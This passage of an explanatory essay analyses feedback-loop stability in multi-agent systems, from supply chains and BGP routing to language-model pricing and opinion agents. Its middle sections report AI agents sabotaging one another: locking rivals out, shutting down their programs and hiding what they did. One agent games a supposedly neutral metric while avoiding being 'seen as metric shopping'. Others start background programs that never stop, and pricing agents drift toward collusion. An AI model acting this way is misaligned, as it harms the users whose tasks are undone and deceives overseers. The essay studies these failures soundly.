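In all four of Jiang and colleagues' teams of identical agents, showing every agent the stock and backlog at each position reduced the variance of orders. The average variance fell from 39 to 20 for DeepSeek-V3, for example, and from 31 to 14 for GPT-5. However, agents with the shared data were also asked to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others were told to decide solely from their own position. Some of the improvement may have come from that request.

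Long and colleagues got a different result with similar data. Information about stock and goods on order gave their agents little benefit and often made the amplification worse. Giving the agents the current level of consumer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding a five-week demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the more advanced models did better with the current figure alone.

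The two studies used different models, prompts and patterns of demand, so it is hard to say which difference matters. The theoretical case is stronger for letting agents see consumer demand, because they can then forecast from the original signal instead of one that other agents have already amplified. This is why the third column of the supply-chain table grows more slowly than the second.

### A line of cars

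Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the car in front gets too close. Engineers call a line of such cars *string stable* if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and *string unstable* if it grows. A car that settles down behind a steady leader can still be part of a string-unstable line.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. A lead car changed speed on a set schedule while the test car followed under automatic control. The researchers fitted an equation with a sensor delay to each car's response to the gap and the difference in speed. They then used the equations to calculate how a line of identical cars would behave, and found that all seven models were string unstable.

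A road test of one of these predictions used a leader and seven identical cars behind it. The leader slowed by 6 mph. By the end of the line the drop had grown to 25 mph, and the last car's cruise control switched itself off. On average, each car amplified the slowdown by only about 23%, so the first follower would have slowed by a little over 7 mph, giving its driver no reason for alarm.

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews several later tests with similar results, including a 2021 experiment in which two automatically controlled cars behind a human driver were string unstable. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, link the problem to settings that keep a short gap. Gunter and colleagues note that cars that keep a fixed distance amplify disturbances, while cars that leave more room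 at higher speeds can avoid doing so. Experimental cars that also receive data from other cars in the line have achieved string stability, much as shared demand data stabilizes a supply chain.

Each of these cars reacts only to the one in front, so on an open road a slowdown travels backward and leaves the line at the last car. If the road is a circle, the first car follows the last, so the chain becomes a feedback loop and each car's amplification raises the loop gain. Gunter and colleagues used the ring as a mathematical test for string instability, because cars that are unstable on a ring are also string unstable on a straight road.

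## Loops with no resting point

Some loops have no resting point, meaning no state that every agent would leave unchanged. An unstable loop can still have one. For example, when cruise control makes a line of cars on a ring road unstable, the cars could still all travel at one steady speed, but any small disturbance carries them away from it.

Suppose two agents edit the same product description. One has instructions to keep it to 600 words or fewer for phone screens, and the other to keep it at 1,000 or more for search engines. The first cuts the text to 600 words, the second expands it to 1,000, and they repeat the cycle for as long as both run.

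One way to tell the two problems apart is to list the states each agent would accept and look for one that is on every list. If such a state exists, the agents may still miss it because they overcorrect or react to old information, and a weaker correction or a shorter delay will often fix that. The two editors' lists do not overlap, so weaker corrections only make the conflict less visible. If each editor makes half the change it wants, the length ends up alternating between 733 and 867 words. If each makes a tenth, it alternates between 789 and 811. With half changes, the loop gain is only 0.25, so the pattern recovers from disturbances, but neither editor ever gets an acceptable text and both keep editing.

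Many conflicts do not allow even this kind of halfway state. If two agents each want a program written in a different language, making them act less often only slows the switching between languages, and shortening the delay speeds it up.

The two Amazon booksellers also had incompatible goals, since no pair of positive prices satisfied both of their pricing rules.

### Two learners that circle their resting point

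A loop can also have a resting point but fail to reach it, however small the agents' steps are. For example, one agent might adjust a number x to reduce the product xy while another adjusts y to increase it. Both can rest at x = 0 and y = 0, because when one number is zero, changing the other does not affect the product.

Suppose each program uses *gradient steps*, a standard method in machine learning. It moves its number in the direction that improves its score, by a step size η times the rate at which the score changes. The product changes by y for each unit of x, and by x for each unit of y, so the rules are:

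- new x = x − ηy
- new y = y + ηx

The table shows the first four steps for η = 0.5, with both programs moving at the same time.

| Step | x | y | Distance from the resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 1.40 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.5 | 1.56 |

The programs spiral away from the resting point. Their distance from it is √(x² + y²). Squaring the two new values and adding them gives (1 + η²)(x² + y²), because the terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), which is greater than one for every step size η. With η = 0.1, one trip around the resting point takes about 63 steps and ends 37% farther out. With η = 0.01, it takes about 628 steps and ends 3% farther out.

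Smaller steps slow the spiral but never reverse it. If the programs take turns, so that the second always uses the first one's newest value, they circle at a roughly constant distance from zero (for any η below 2). Adding a weak pull toward zero is enough to make them settle. With η = 0.1 and simultaneous moves, if each program also shrinks its number by 1% per step, the distance falls by about 0.5% per step. No such adjustment would help the two editors, because they have no shared state to approach.

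### Routing preferences that form a circle

The internet consists of many separately run networks that carry one another's traffic. Under the Border Gateway Protocol, each network announces to its neighbours the route it currently uses to reach a destination, and selects among the routes its neighbours announce according to its operator's preferences. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) showed that preferences that look reasonable individually can leave the networks with no stable set of routes. The paper's example, BAD GADGET, has four networks and a destination, but three networks are enough.

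Let A, B and C each have a direct link to the destination. A's operator would rather send traffic through B, B's through C, and C's through A, perhaps because each has a cheap contract with that neighbour. Each accepts the indirect route only while the neighbour uses its own direct link. One possible sequence of changes is:

| Change | A | B | C | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | direct | direct | direct | |
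| 1 | via B | direct | direct | A prefers to go through B |
| 2 | via B | via C | direct | B prefers to go through C |
| 3 | direct | via C | direct | B no longer uses its direct link |
| 4 | direct | via C | via A | C prefers to go through A |
| 5 | direct | direct | via A | C no longer uses its direct link |
| 6 | via B | direct | via A | A prefers to go through B |
| 7 | via B | direct | direct | A no longer uses its direct link |

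The seventh change restores the routes that followed the first, so the cycle can repeat forever. A different order of changes would not lead to a resting point, because there each network would have to go through its neighbour exactly when that neighbour goes direct. Any two neighbours would then have to make opposite choices, which is impossible for three networks in a circle with only two choices. It is possible for two networks that prefer each other's links, and they have two resting points. In each, one network goes direct and the other goes through it.

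Griffin and colleagues call such a circle of preferences a *dispute wheel*. They prove that without one, exactly one stable set of routes exists and the protocol always reaches it. The protocol will also settle after any combination of links fails. Like the small-gain condition, the absence of a dispute wheel is sufficient for stability but not necessary. One of their examples contains a dispute wheel but has a stable set of routes because of one extra link. If that link fails, no stable set remains, even though no preferences have changed. A set of agents could likewise work well together until they lost a resource that had kept their goals compatible.

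Another example, NAUGHTY GADGET, has exactly one stable set of routes, but the networks can oscillate for an arbitrarily long time before reaching it. Observing oscillation therefore does not prove that a loop has no resting point. Working this out from the networks' preferences is also hard. Griffin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable set of routes exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. Operators also do not fully publish their preferences.

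The usual remedy for unstable routes was *route flap damping*, which makes a network temporarily ignore a route that changes too often. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan specified it in 1998, partly to address another kind of oscillation, in which a router that fails under a flood of updates adds to the load on others, which may then fail too. Reducing the flood helps in that case because the routers can all work normally under a lighter load. Griffin and colleagues point out that in a policy dispute, damping only makes the oscillation run in "slow motion". It also hides the cause, since a dispute then looks the same as a faulty router.

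A proposed extension of the protocol deals with the dispute directly. Each message carries a history of the route changes that led to it, and a cycle in that history reveals the conflicting preferences. If the networks then refuse the routes involved, the protocol always settles, but some network has to give up a preferred route. At the time of the proposal, nobody knew how often such disputes occurred in practice, or whether they had caused any of the instability that other researchers had measured on the internet.

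### Instructions that never say when to stop

Agents with compatible goals can still keep each other busy if their instructions don't define when the work is done. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents with email accounts, file storage and access to a shared chat server. In one test, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, saw no further changes and stopped. In the next test, the researcher asked Ash to record the time of each check in a file and to monitor that same file, so each check changed the file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

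The researcher then told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Under that instruction, each message requires exactly one reply, so no message can be the last. The conversation became a joint project in which the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other.

Published accounts differ on how long this relay lasted. The February 2026 version of *Agents of Chaos* gives at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The later web version gives about one hour, on February 8, after which the agents themselves stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the relay going. The shorter figure is better supported. The later version links the case to the original logs, and the *Agents of Chaos* website has a page for corrections found by checking the paper against those logs.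 Also, 60,000 tokens over nine days would be fewer than five per minute, which is very few for two agents that answer every message. The later version gives no token count, so it is unknown how many tokens the relay used.

If the relay did last an hour, the agents supplied an ending that their instructions lacked, so it was not an endless loop. In the incident that prompted the test, two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their owner shut one down in alarm. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages, so that was not an endless loop either.

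A clearer case from the same study involved a single agent whose owner told it to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to messages it had already answered, and the researchers eventually restricted it to unread messages. The new instruction has a resting point because the agent has no reason to act when nothing is unread.

A well-defined end can work even for a very large group of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents had a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and a program graded each submission. A correct proof stays correct, so no agent had a reason to undo another's finished work. A lead agent that assigned tasks and a shared database in which agents claimed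 them also helped keep order. The researchers seem to have worried more about the team stopping too early than about it failing to stop, since their software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

### Three agents and one server

In another of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic gave three agents goals that could not all be met. Each agent was told to migrate the same Python program, which ran on a shared server, to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The agents were copies of the same model, each working from its own virtual machine, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

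All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others', cutting off access, shutting down programs and disguising what they were doing. The sabotage became more aggressive over time.

The conflicting instructions explain why the agents kept undoing one another's work, but not why the conflict escalated. The escalation looks more like positive feedback. An agent that interprets an overwritten file as an attack defends itself, its defence obstructs the other two, and they respond more forcefully. Anthropic did not measure how strongly each agent reacted to the others, so this remains an interpretation.

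Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth group contained the runs that never settled.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled after four hours |
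| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, mostly within two hours |

For Mythos 5, that is about 118 of the 120 runs. The figure describes only how the runs ended. Both Mythos models often locked the other agents out first, and in some runs they then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action sooner. The experiment covers one scenario with identical agents, so it gives little idea of how a mixed group would behave. The differences between models are still relevant to whether the loop or the agents caused the outcomes.

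### How a truce creates a resting point

Under the original instructions, a server running the Rust version satisfies one agent and gives the other two a reason to change it. The same is true of the other two languages. Locking two of the agents out stops their changes, but they still have a reason to make them, so the conflict would probably resume if they regained access.

A truce changes what the agents are trying to do. In many of the successful runs, they recognized that the others were not hostile but were following conflicting instructions. They apologized in notes left with the code, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to intervene. Once every agent follows the rule "leave the server alone until a person decides", all three can accept whatever is running on it. The person can then make the truce permanent by choosing one language and giving the other two agents something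 else to do.

Such a truce lasts only while the agents follow the new rule. An agent restarted with its original instructions and no record of the agreement would presumably begin the migration again, though Anthropic does not report testing this.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents found a resting point without a human. They agreed to compare how well the program ran in each language and keep the winner, which replaced three incompatible goals with a shared one. The procedure was less neutral than it looked, because in the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent searched for measures that would seem fair but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Under the agreement the agents had negotiated among themselves, the other two conceded gracefully and gave up what their users had asked for. Those users might well have preferred that the conflict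 be left unresolved and brought to their attention.

People can also settle the order of priority before the agents start. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated environments in which several users' agents shared a resource. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some agents overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results when the agents shared a budget. The study supports settling priorities in advance only indirectly, because it measured group performance, not whether the loops had resting points.

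Changing one agent's goal may be enough to make the loop settle. In the three-network example, suppose C's operator ranks the direct route first. C then goes direct, B goes through C as it prefers, and A, which can no longer go through B, uses its direct link. None of the three can switch to a route it ranks higher, so the routes stop changing.

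## Measuring gain and delay in language-model agents

The stability conditions are useful only if we can put numbers into them. The writer and the reviewer follow explicit arithmetic rules, so we can read their gains directly from those rules. A language model has no such rule, so we have to measure its gain experimentally.

### A procedure with a worked example

1. Choose a numerical output that the next agent reacts to, such as a price, an order size, a request rate or a stated probability.
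2. Save the agent's whole context at one moment. Run the agent many times from that point, half the time with a small change to one input.
3. Divide the difference between the two average outputs by the change in the input. This is the agent's gain at that point.
4. Repeat with larger and smaller changes, in both directions, and from other histories.
5. Measure the other agents in the same way and predict how the connected system will behave. Then connect the agents, disturb one of them and compare.

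The many runs are necessary because identical inputs can produce different outputs, as Long and colleagues found in the Beer Game. A wiring diagram cannot replace the measurements either. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can see from what changes its beliefs, and only the latter contributes to gain.

In a hypothetical example, agents A and B sell the same kettle, and each sets its price after seeing the other's. A developer tests each agent alone, showing it each of two rival prices 50 times.

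| Agent | Average price if rival charges $20 | Average price if rival charges $22 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $19.60 | $20.80 | 0.6 |
| B | $20.10 | $22.70 | 1.3 |

The loop gain is 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78, which suggests a stable pair. But if each agent's price varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of $1, the standard error is about $0.14 for an average of 50 prices, $0.20 for the difference between two averages, and 0.10 for each agent's gain. Combining the two agents gives a 95% range for the loop gain of roughly 0.50 to 1.06, so the pair could still be unstable. With 200 trials at each price, or 800 in all, the range narrows to between 0.64 and 0.92. Raising the rival's price to $28 instead of $22 would reduce the uncertainty even more, but only if the agents respond in proportion over the whole range.

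If the loop gain is 0.78, an extra $2 on A's price should shrink to $1.56, $1.22 and $0.95 over the next three trips around the loop. The gains also imply that, even when nobody disturbs the pair, A's price should vary with a standard deviation of about $1.86 instead of $1, because each agent's random variation now returns through the other. If the connected agents behave differently, either the estimates are wrong or the agents respond to something the developer left out.

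The developer can use the same trials to measure delay by changing the rival's price for one round only, keeping all later inputs the same in both sets of runs, and recording when A's price moves. The delay will usually vary. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, measures separately whether a message gets a direct reply and how long the reply takes. Some replies may arrive after the recording stops, and ignoring them makes the delay look shorter than it is. For a stability estimate, the longest delay that occurs regularly is a more cautious choice than the average.

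### Gain depends on history, instructions and software

The best numerical evidence comes from pricing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods and estimated how strongly each agent's price followed its own last price and its rival's. The response to the rival's price was 0.103 when the prompt told the agents not to undermine profitability, and 0.022 when it reminded them that lower prices sell more.

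*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the opposite order. The response also depended on which part of the run Garra analysed.

| Periods | Prompt | Response to own last price | Response to rival's last price | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–150 | Protect profit | 0.610 | 0.329 | 0.939 |
| 2–150 | Lower prices sell more | 0.269 | 0.526 | 0.795 |
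| 101–300 | Protect profit | 0.919 | 0.077 | 0.996 |
| 101–300 | Lower prices sell more | 0.829 | 0.165 | 0.994 |

If both agents follow the fitted equation, the last column gives the fraction of a shared price rise that remains from one period to the next. At 0.795 the rise halves in three periods, while at 0.996 halving takes about 170. The agents reacted less to each other later on, yet a shared price rise would have lasted far longer. Garra gives standard errors for the separate coefficients, which do not establish that their sum is below one. He also warns that prices had often stopped moving by about period 150, so the later figures may mostly reflect that.

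An agent's behaviour also depends on the software around the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with different interfaces. Agents that saw the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and set a price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that received summaries and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods moved toward the competitive price. A simple rule reproduced much of the second group's behaviour: keep most of the old plan, favour prices that recently made money, and occasionally try a slightly higher one. A language model's policy can thus be approximated by a simple rule, but the rule is specific to one set-up. A developer should measure the agent as it will run in practice, together with the software that assembles its context.

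### Thresholds and text

Suppose a seller either keeps its price at $20 or drops it to $15, and a $1 cut by its rival raises the chance of a drop from 10% to 60%. The average price falls by $2.50, which gives a gain of 2.5, although the seller never changes its price by $2.50. A cut of 10 cents might have no effect. A single average gain would not show such a threshold, but testing cuts of several sizes can reveal it.

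Conversations between agents also have thresholds, where a slight disturbance can change a message and, through the shared transcript, the later discussion. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) studies these points in groups of agents by altering values inside the model. Its experiments locate sensitive points but don't show how often normal inputs trigger them. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) describes a more ordinary source of disturbance. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, which can be enough to change a language model's output.

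When the output is text, the analyst must also choose how to measure a change in it. The usual methods are to convert the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, or to have another model score it. Neither gives a natural unit, and a loop can look settled on one scale while it still moves on another. In Shrivastava's drafts, for example, the meaning settled but the length kept growing.

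In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a known quantity is preserved when it is converted into text and back. They stored each agent's opinion as a probability outside the language model. The model turned the probability into a comment, a scoring step turned the comment back into a number, and a fixed rule updated the listeners' opinions. The researchers set the agents' stubbornness, then estimated it from the changes in opinion. For all four models, the estimates ranked the seven levels of stubbornness correctly, but the highest level, 32, was estimated at between 25 and 30.

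Small distortions still had large effects. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an opinion of 0.35 arrived as 0.24, while opinions on the other side arrived almost unchanged. When all agents were easily persuaded, a group that should have settled at 0.50 settled at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, and 0.50 with GPT-5.4. At a loop gain of 0.97, a steady push of 0.01 per round moves the resting point by 0.33, which an experimenter who measures only gain would miss. The study also provides little evidence about how language models change their own minds, because the fixed rule updated the agents' opinions.

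### Why logs of a running loop can mislead

Gain estimated from the logs of agents that are already connected can have the wrong sign, although this method would take less work. In the earlier example, the writer starts each draft from scratch and the reviewer requests a cut of half the excess. If one client's material adds 60 words to every draft and another's adds 150, the drafts settle at 40 and 100 words too long, with requested cuts of 20 and 50 words.

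Each word of cut requested shortens the draft by one word. In the two logs, however, each extra word of requested cut goes with two extra words of draft, so someone comparing them may wrongly conclude that asking for cuts makes drafts longer. The two is the inverse of the reviewer's gain of 0.5, so the comparison measures the reviewer's response to the draft instead of the writer's response to the request.

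Similarly, two copies of one model may drift toward the same opinion because both favour it, though the logs will look as if one had persuaded the other. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) presents a statistical method to separate real influence from three biases: the model's default view on the topic, a tendency to agree with the statement in the prompt, and a pull toward the view of the agent that spoke first. In that study, the effects of influence and bias both faded as the conversation went on, so an estimate from late rounds may miss most of the interaction.

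A loop at rest is especially uninformative because nothing varies. Logs also cannot show how an agent would respond to a price its rival never charged.

Software agents can be reset to an earlier point and rerun with changed inputs, which is rarely possible with people. Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran that period. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The researchers also erased some of the agent's other notes, so the trials changed more than one thing. Rerunning a period with only the rival's last price changed would measure gain directly.

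### Models fitted to agents' conversations

Most attempts to fit equations to real conversations use models from research on human opinion. In the DeGroot model, each agent moves toward the average of its neighbours' opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull toward the agent's starting opinion.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, modelled opinion changes with an equation that pulls each agent toward a hidden "anchor", an opinion that its neighbours do not affect. Three agents in a ring diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms and revised their stated probabilities over five rounds. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the equation to two runs of a case and used it to predict a third. In the table, a score of 1 means the equation predicted the changes in opinion perfectly, 0 means it did no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative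 score means it did worse.

| Model | Anchor equation, runs used for fitting | Anchor equation, new run | DeGroot, new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 |

Pokharel and Dantu report that the equation fitted all three models fairly well but made useful predictions for only one. Without the new runs, the 0.61 for gpt-oss-20b would have looked like a success. They add that five rounds are too few to estimate the anchor's pull precisely in a single run, where the uncertainty range included zero for 46% to 87% of agents, depending on the model.

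In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted several such equations to groups of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. The weight on neighbours' opinions ranged from 0.004 for Llama 3.1 on gun control to 0.17 for Qwen3 on vaccines. A pull on the whole group toward one opinion usually mattered more, and including it cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance, so the weights might differ with other prompts.

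By my reading of the weights, a disturbance shared by all the agents would shrink by between 17% and 39% per step.

That is not evidence of stability, however, because the method requires positive weights that add up to one, and disturbances cannot grow under such an equation, however the agents behave. The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models have the same restriction. They also keep every opinion within the group's starting range, but in 77% of Pokharel and Dantu's Llama runs, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value.

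Other results are mixed. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that both classical models described DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 agents well but Mistral Large agents poorly. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to discussions up to round 7 and reports that it predicted rounds 8 to 10 well. Predicting later rounds is a real test of the model, but an easy one if the opinions had mostly settled by then. Itkin, whose delay experiments used a similar equation, withdrew an analysis that had seemed to recover the equation's coefficients from debate logs.

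### A stability budget for an agent that changes its own rules

An agent may also change its gain while the loop is running. Eslami and Yu model an agent that controls a physical process and can adjust the controller's settings, switch to another controller, rearrange its own workflow or revise its goal. Their condition for stability works like a budget:

settling rate > adaptation cost + goal-change cost + delay cost + switching cost

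The settling rate is how quickly disturbances fade if the agent changes nothing and responds immediately. The adaptation and goal-change penalties are each a speed of change multiplied by the system's sensitivity to that change, and the delay penalty is the total delay multiplied by a similar sensitivity. A switch can suddenly enlarge a disturbance by a factor of at most ν, so the switching penalty is ln ν divided by the average time between switches. Rearranging the workflow adds another penalty of the same form.

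In their simulated example, the settling rate is 0.609 per second. The table shows their two test cases and adds a third with the same constants and a moderate value for each variable.

| Case | Adaptation | Delay | Switching | Left from 0.609 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adaptation, 0.03 s delay, switch every 4 s | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.197 | 0.217 |
| Fast adaptation, 0.2 s delay, switch every 0.4 s | 2.800 | 0.500 | 1.971 | −4.662 |
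| Moderate adaptation, 0.1 s delay, switch every 4 s | 0.320 | 0.250 | 0.197 | −0.158 |

The first case settled in simulation and the second diverged, but the second is a weak test because its adaptation cost alone is more than four times the budget. In the third case, each cost alone would fit within the budget, but together they exceed it. That system might still be stable, since staying within the budget is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

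A better test varied only delay and switching. Without delay, the formula guarantees stability if switches are at least 1.30 seconds apart on average, and the simulated system became unstable at about that interval. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises the minimum to 2.2 seconds. For delays above 0.24 seconds, the formula doesn't guarantee stability, no matter how rarely the agent switches.

The agent in all of these simulations was a pair of short formulas rather than a language model, and Eslami and Yu took the constants from the known equations of the simulated process. They acknowledge that such bounds may be hard to verify for a language model. Researchers can log delays and switches, but the bounds on sensitivity must hold in every state the system might reach, and a sample of trials cannot establish that. The framework is also limited to one agent, and it sets the ambiguity of language to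 zero, which leaves out much of what happens when two agents exchange text.

### Does control theory apply to language models?

Some researchers hold that control theory applies directly to language-model agents. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work that treats language models as dynamical systems and analyses their stability and how far outside inputs can steer them. Du and Chan list counterparts in networked control and conclude from them that "existing control machinery remains directly applicable". A good argument for this view is that a late correction has the same effect whether a slow network or a slow model caused the delay, and the small-gain theorem does not depend on how an agent works internally.

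The opposing view is that control theory offers only an analogy until someone fits a model to the agents in question and tests its predictions. A theorem guarantees its conclusion only where its conditions hold, and nobody has established a worst-case gain for a language model. Du and Chan concede much of this, calling their own stability guarantee a "design template, not a theorem" and naming the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

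For loops made only of language-model agents, the second view fits the evidence better. An equation that looked reasonable for gpt-oss-20b predicted new runs worse than a constant would have, and how strongly one pricing agent responded to another changed several-fold within a run. The theory is still useful before any fitting, because it shows what to measure and which changes are likely to make a loop less stable. But a numerical limit, such as a maximum safe delay, requires a tested model.

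The most direct test would measure each agent alone, predict the delay or gain at which the agents become unstable when connected, then connect them and check the prediction. None of the conversation and pricing studies above did this, since they fitted their equations to agents that were already connected. Itkin's numerical debates came closer, but the code set the correction strength and the lag, so nobody had to measure them.

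## When to attribute instability to the loop and when to an agent

After connected agents oscillate or run away, their owners have to decide what to change and sometimes who should pay for the damage. The argument for blaming the loop, and not any one agent, has three premises:

1. Each agent meets a reasonable specification by itself.
2. Replacing any one agent with another that meets the same specification leaves the instability in place.
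3. Changing the delay, the coupling or the number of agents, while keeping every policy the same, removes the instability.

One can check the three premises with a *solo test*, a *replacement test* and a *connection test*. The writer and reviewer from the first example satisfy all three when the reviewer runs four times per draft. Both agents passed their developer's tests. Any other reviewer that asked for half the difference would have caused the same runaway, and setting the timer back to one run per draft would have stopped it.

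The replacement and connection tests each change one thing and look for a change in the result. *Interventionist* theories define causation in the same way: X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, which can affect Y only through X. Giving patients a drug is not surgical if they recover because they expect to, since the treatment then affects recovery independently of the drug.

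### What each test can establish

Passing a solo test rules out only the faults that the agent's specification covers. The reviewer's specification fixed the size of its requests but not how often it could repeat them, so the repeated notes did not violate it. A more informative solo test keeps the agent's input constant. If the output still swings or grows, the agent is unstable even without the loop.

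The result of a replacement test depends on which agents the specification allows. If it allows an agent that ignores its input, some replacement will always end the instability, because such an agent opens the loop. The specification therefore has to require the agent to respond to its input.

Replacing agents one at a time can also miss a fault that two of them share. Suppose two reviewers each ask the writer to cut half the excess length, their notes arrive three drafts late, and the writer edits its current text to carry out both requests. The total correction strength is 1, above the stability limit of 0.445 for that delay. The specification allows a reviewer to request a cut of anywhere from a tenth to a half of the excess. Replacing one reviewer with one that requests only a tenth lowers the total to 0.6, which is still unstable, so a developer who tries each replacement separately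 would conclude that neither reviewer was at fault. Replacing both lowers the total to 0.2, and the draft length settles.

Geneticists face the same difficulty when a second group of genes takes over after the first fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they can keep one group inactive while varying the other. The equivalent for agents is to test replacements in combination.

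In a connection test, it is difficult to change the connection without changing anything else. An operator who shortens a delay by switching to a faster model has also changed an agent's policy, so a return to stability would not show which change was responsible. The size of the change also matters. With a correction strength of 0.5, cutting the lag from five rounds to four leaves the loop unstable, while cutting it from three to two makes it stable. Someone who tried only the cut from five to four might wrongly conclude that delay had nothing to do with the instability.

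Sometimes no change to the connection helps, as with the two editors whose length limits were incompatible. The fault is then in the combination of instructions, and at least one editor's instructions have to change.

### Two booksellers and the same 21%

The most serious objection to blaming the loop is that the three premises, even if all true, show only that the connection is a cause of the instability. They don't rule out the agents' policies as another cause. The loop gain is a product of the agents' own gains, so changing the agents' policies can remove the instability just as well as changing the connection.

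For example, two booksellers' programs drove a book's price to $23.7 million with a loop gain of 1.268. The price would have stopped rising if the gain had fallen to 1.

| Who changes | profnath's multiplier | bordeebook's multiplier | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.9983 | 1.2706 | 1.268 |
| Only profnath | 0.7870 | 1.2706 | 1.000 |
| Only bordeebook | 0.9983 | 1.0017 | 1.000 |
| Both, by the same percentage | 0.8864 | 1.1282 | 1.000 |

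Either seller alone could have stopped the rise by cutting its multiplier by 21.2%, or the two could have stopped it together by each cutting theirs by 11.2%. Because the required cut is the same for either seller, we can't tell from this arithmetic which one was at fault.

Blaming bordeebook because only its multiplier was above one means assuming that matching the rival's price is neutral, and the loop-gain formula contains no such assumption. For some agents, comparing the gain with one isn't even meaningful, because the gain has units. If an agent adds servers when waiting times rise, its gain is a number of servers per second of waiting. Measured per minute, that gain is 60 times as large, while the gain from servers back to waiting time is 60 times smaller, so only the product around the loop is independent of the units.

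A norm can assign fault to one seller, which the arithmetic alone cannot do. Under the rule "no seller may respond with a gain above one", bordeebook is at fault and profnath is not. Such a rule is reasonable because each seller can check its own compliance without knowing anything about the other, and if both comply, their prices cannot run away upward. The rule also reflects how each program would behave with other partners. If most sellers charge between 95% and 100% of a rival's price, bordeebook's program would produce runaway prices when paired with any of them, and profnath's with none of them.

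The rule is too lenient for larger groups. In the earlier example, three agents each responded with 0.6 times the sum of the others' changes. All three satisfied the rule, but disturbances still grew by 20% per round.

The verdict differs under other norms. If every pricing program must have a maximum price, both sellers were at fault. If sellers may list only books they own, bordeebook was at fault, provided Eisen guessed correctly that it had no copy.

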